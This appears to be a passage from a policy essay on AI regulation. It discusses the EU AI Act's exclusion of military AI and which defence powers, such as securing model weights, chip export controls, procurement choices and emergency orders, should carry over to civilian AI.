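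The EU AI Act's exclusion of military AI respects the limits of the EU's powers, but it also allows an army to use AI that would be unlawful for an employer. The Act gives nobody the job of checking that AI. Military AI remains subject to the laws of war and to national constitutions, but each country's parliament has to make its own rules for it, and few have made detailed ones. The useful part of the European approach for regulators elsewhere is that the exclusion depends on how people use a system, so a government cannot remove a civilian product from ordinary law by calling it strategic.

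### Which defence powers transfer

The power to protect secrets from foreign governments transfers well to AI. A state may set security standards for the weights of the most capable models, check who has access to them, and share intelligence about attacks with developers in confidence. Export controls on advanced chips also transfer, because the chips have known military uses and few companies make them. Export controls on models are harder to justify and, like any other licence for a model, need published standards and a quick appeal.

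The state's freedom as a customer applies fully to AI. An army can reject a model for any honest reason, including the maker's restrictions on its use, and can keep it out of the systems that contractors build for the army. It should not be able to punish the company's other customers or use procurement to retaliate for speech. Before a domestic supplier loses the right to compete, it should hear the accusation against it and be able to respond, unless waiting would create a real danger.

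The compulsory orders and emergency powers used in defence regulation transfer to AI only for short periods and specific needs, and only when a statute authorises them and a court can review them. Judges' general deference to military commanders does not transfer to civilian AI, nor does the power to keep the rules secret. Public ownership of the whole frontier industry would need evidence that security standards, inspections and a public competitor would not be enough, and nobody has produced that evidence.
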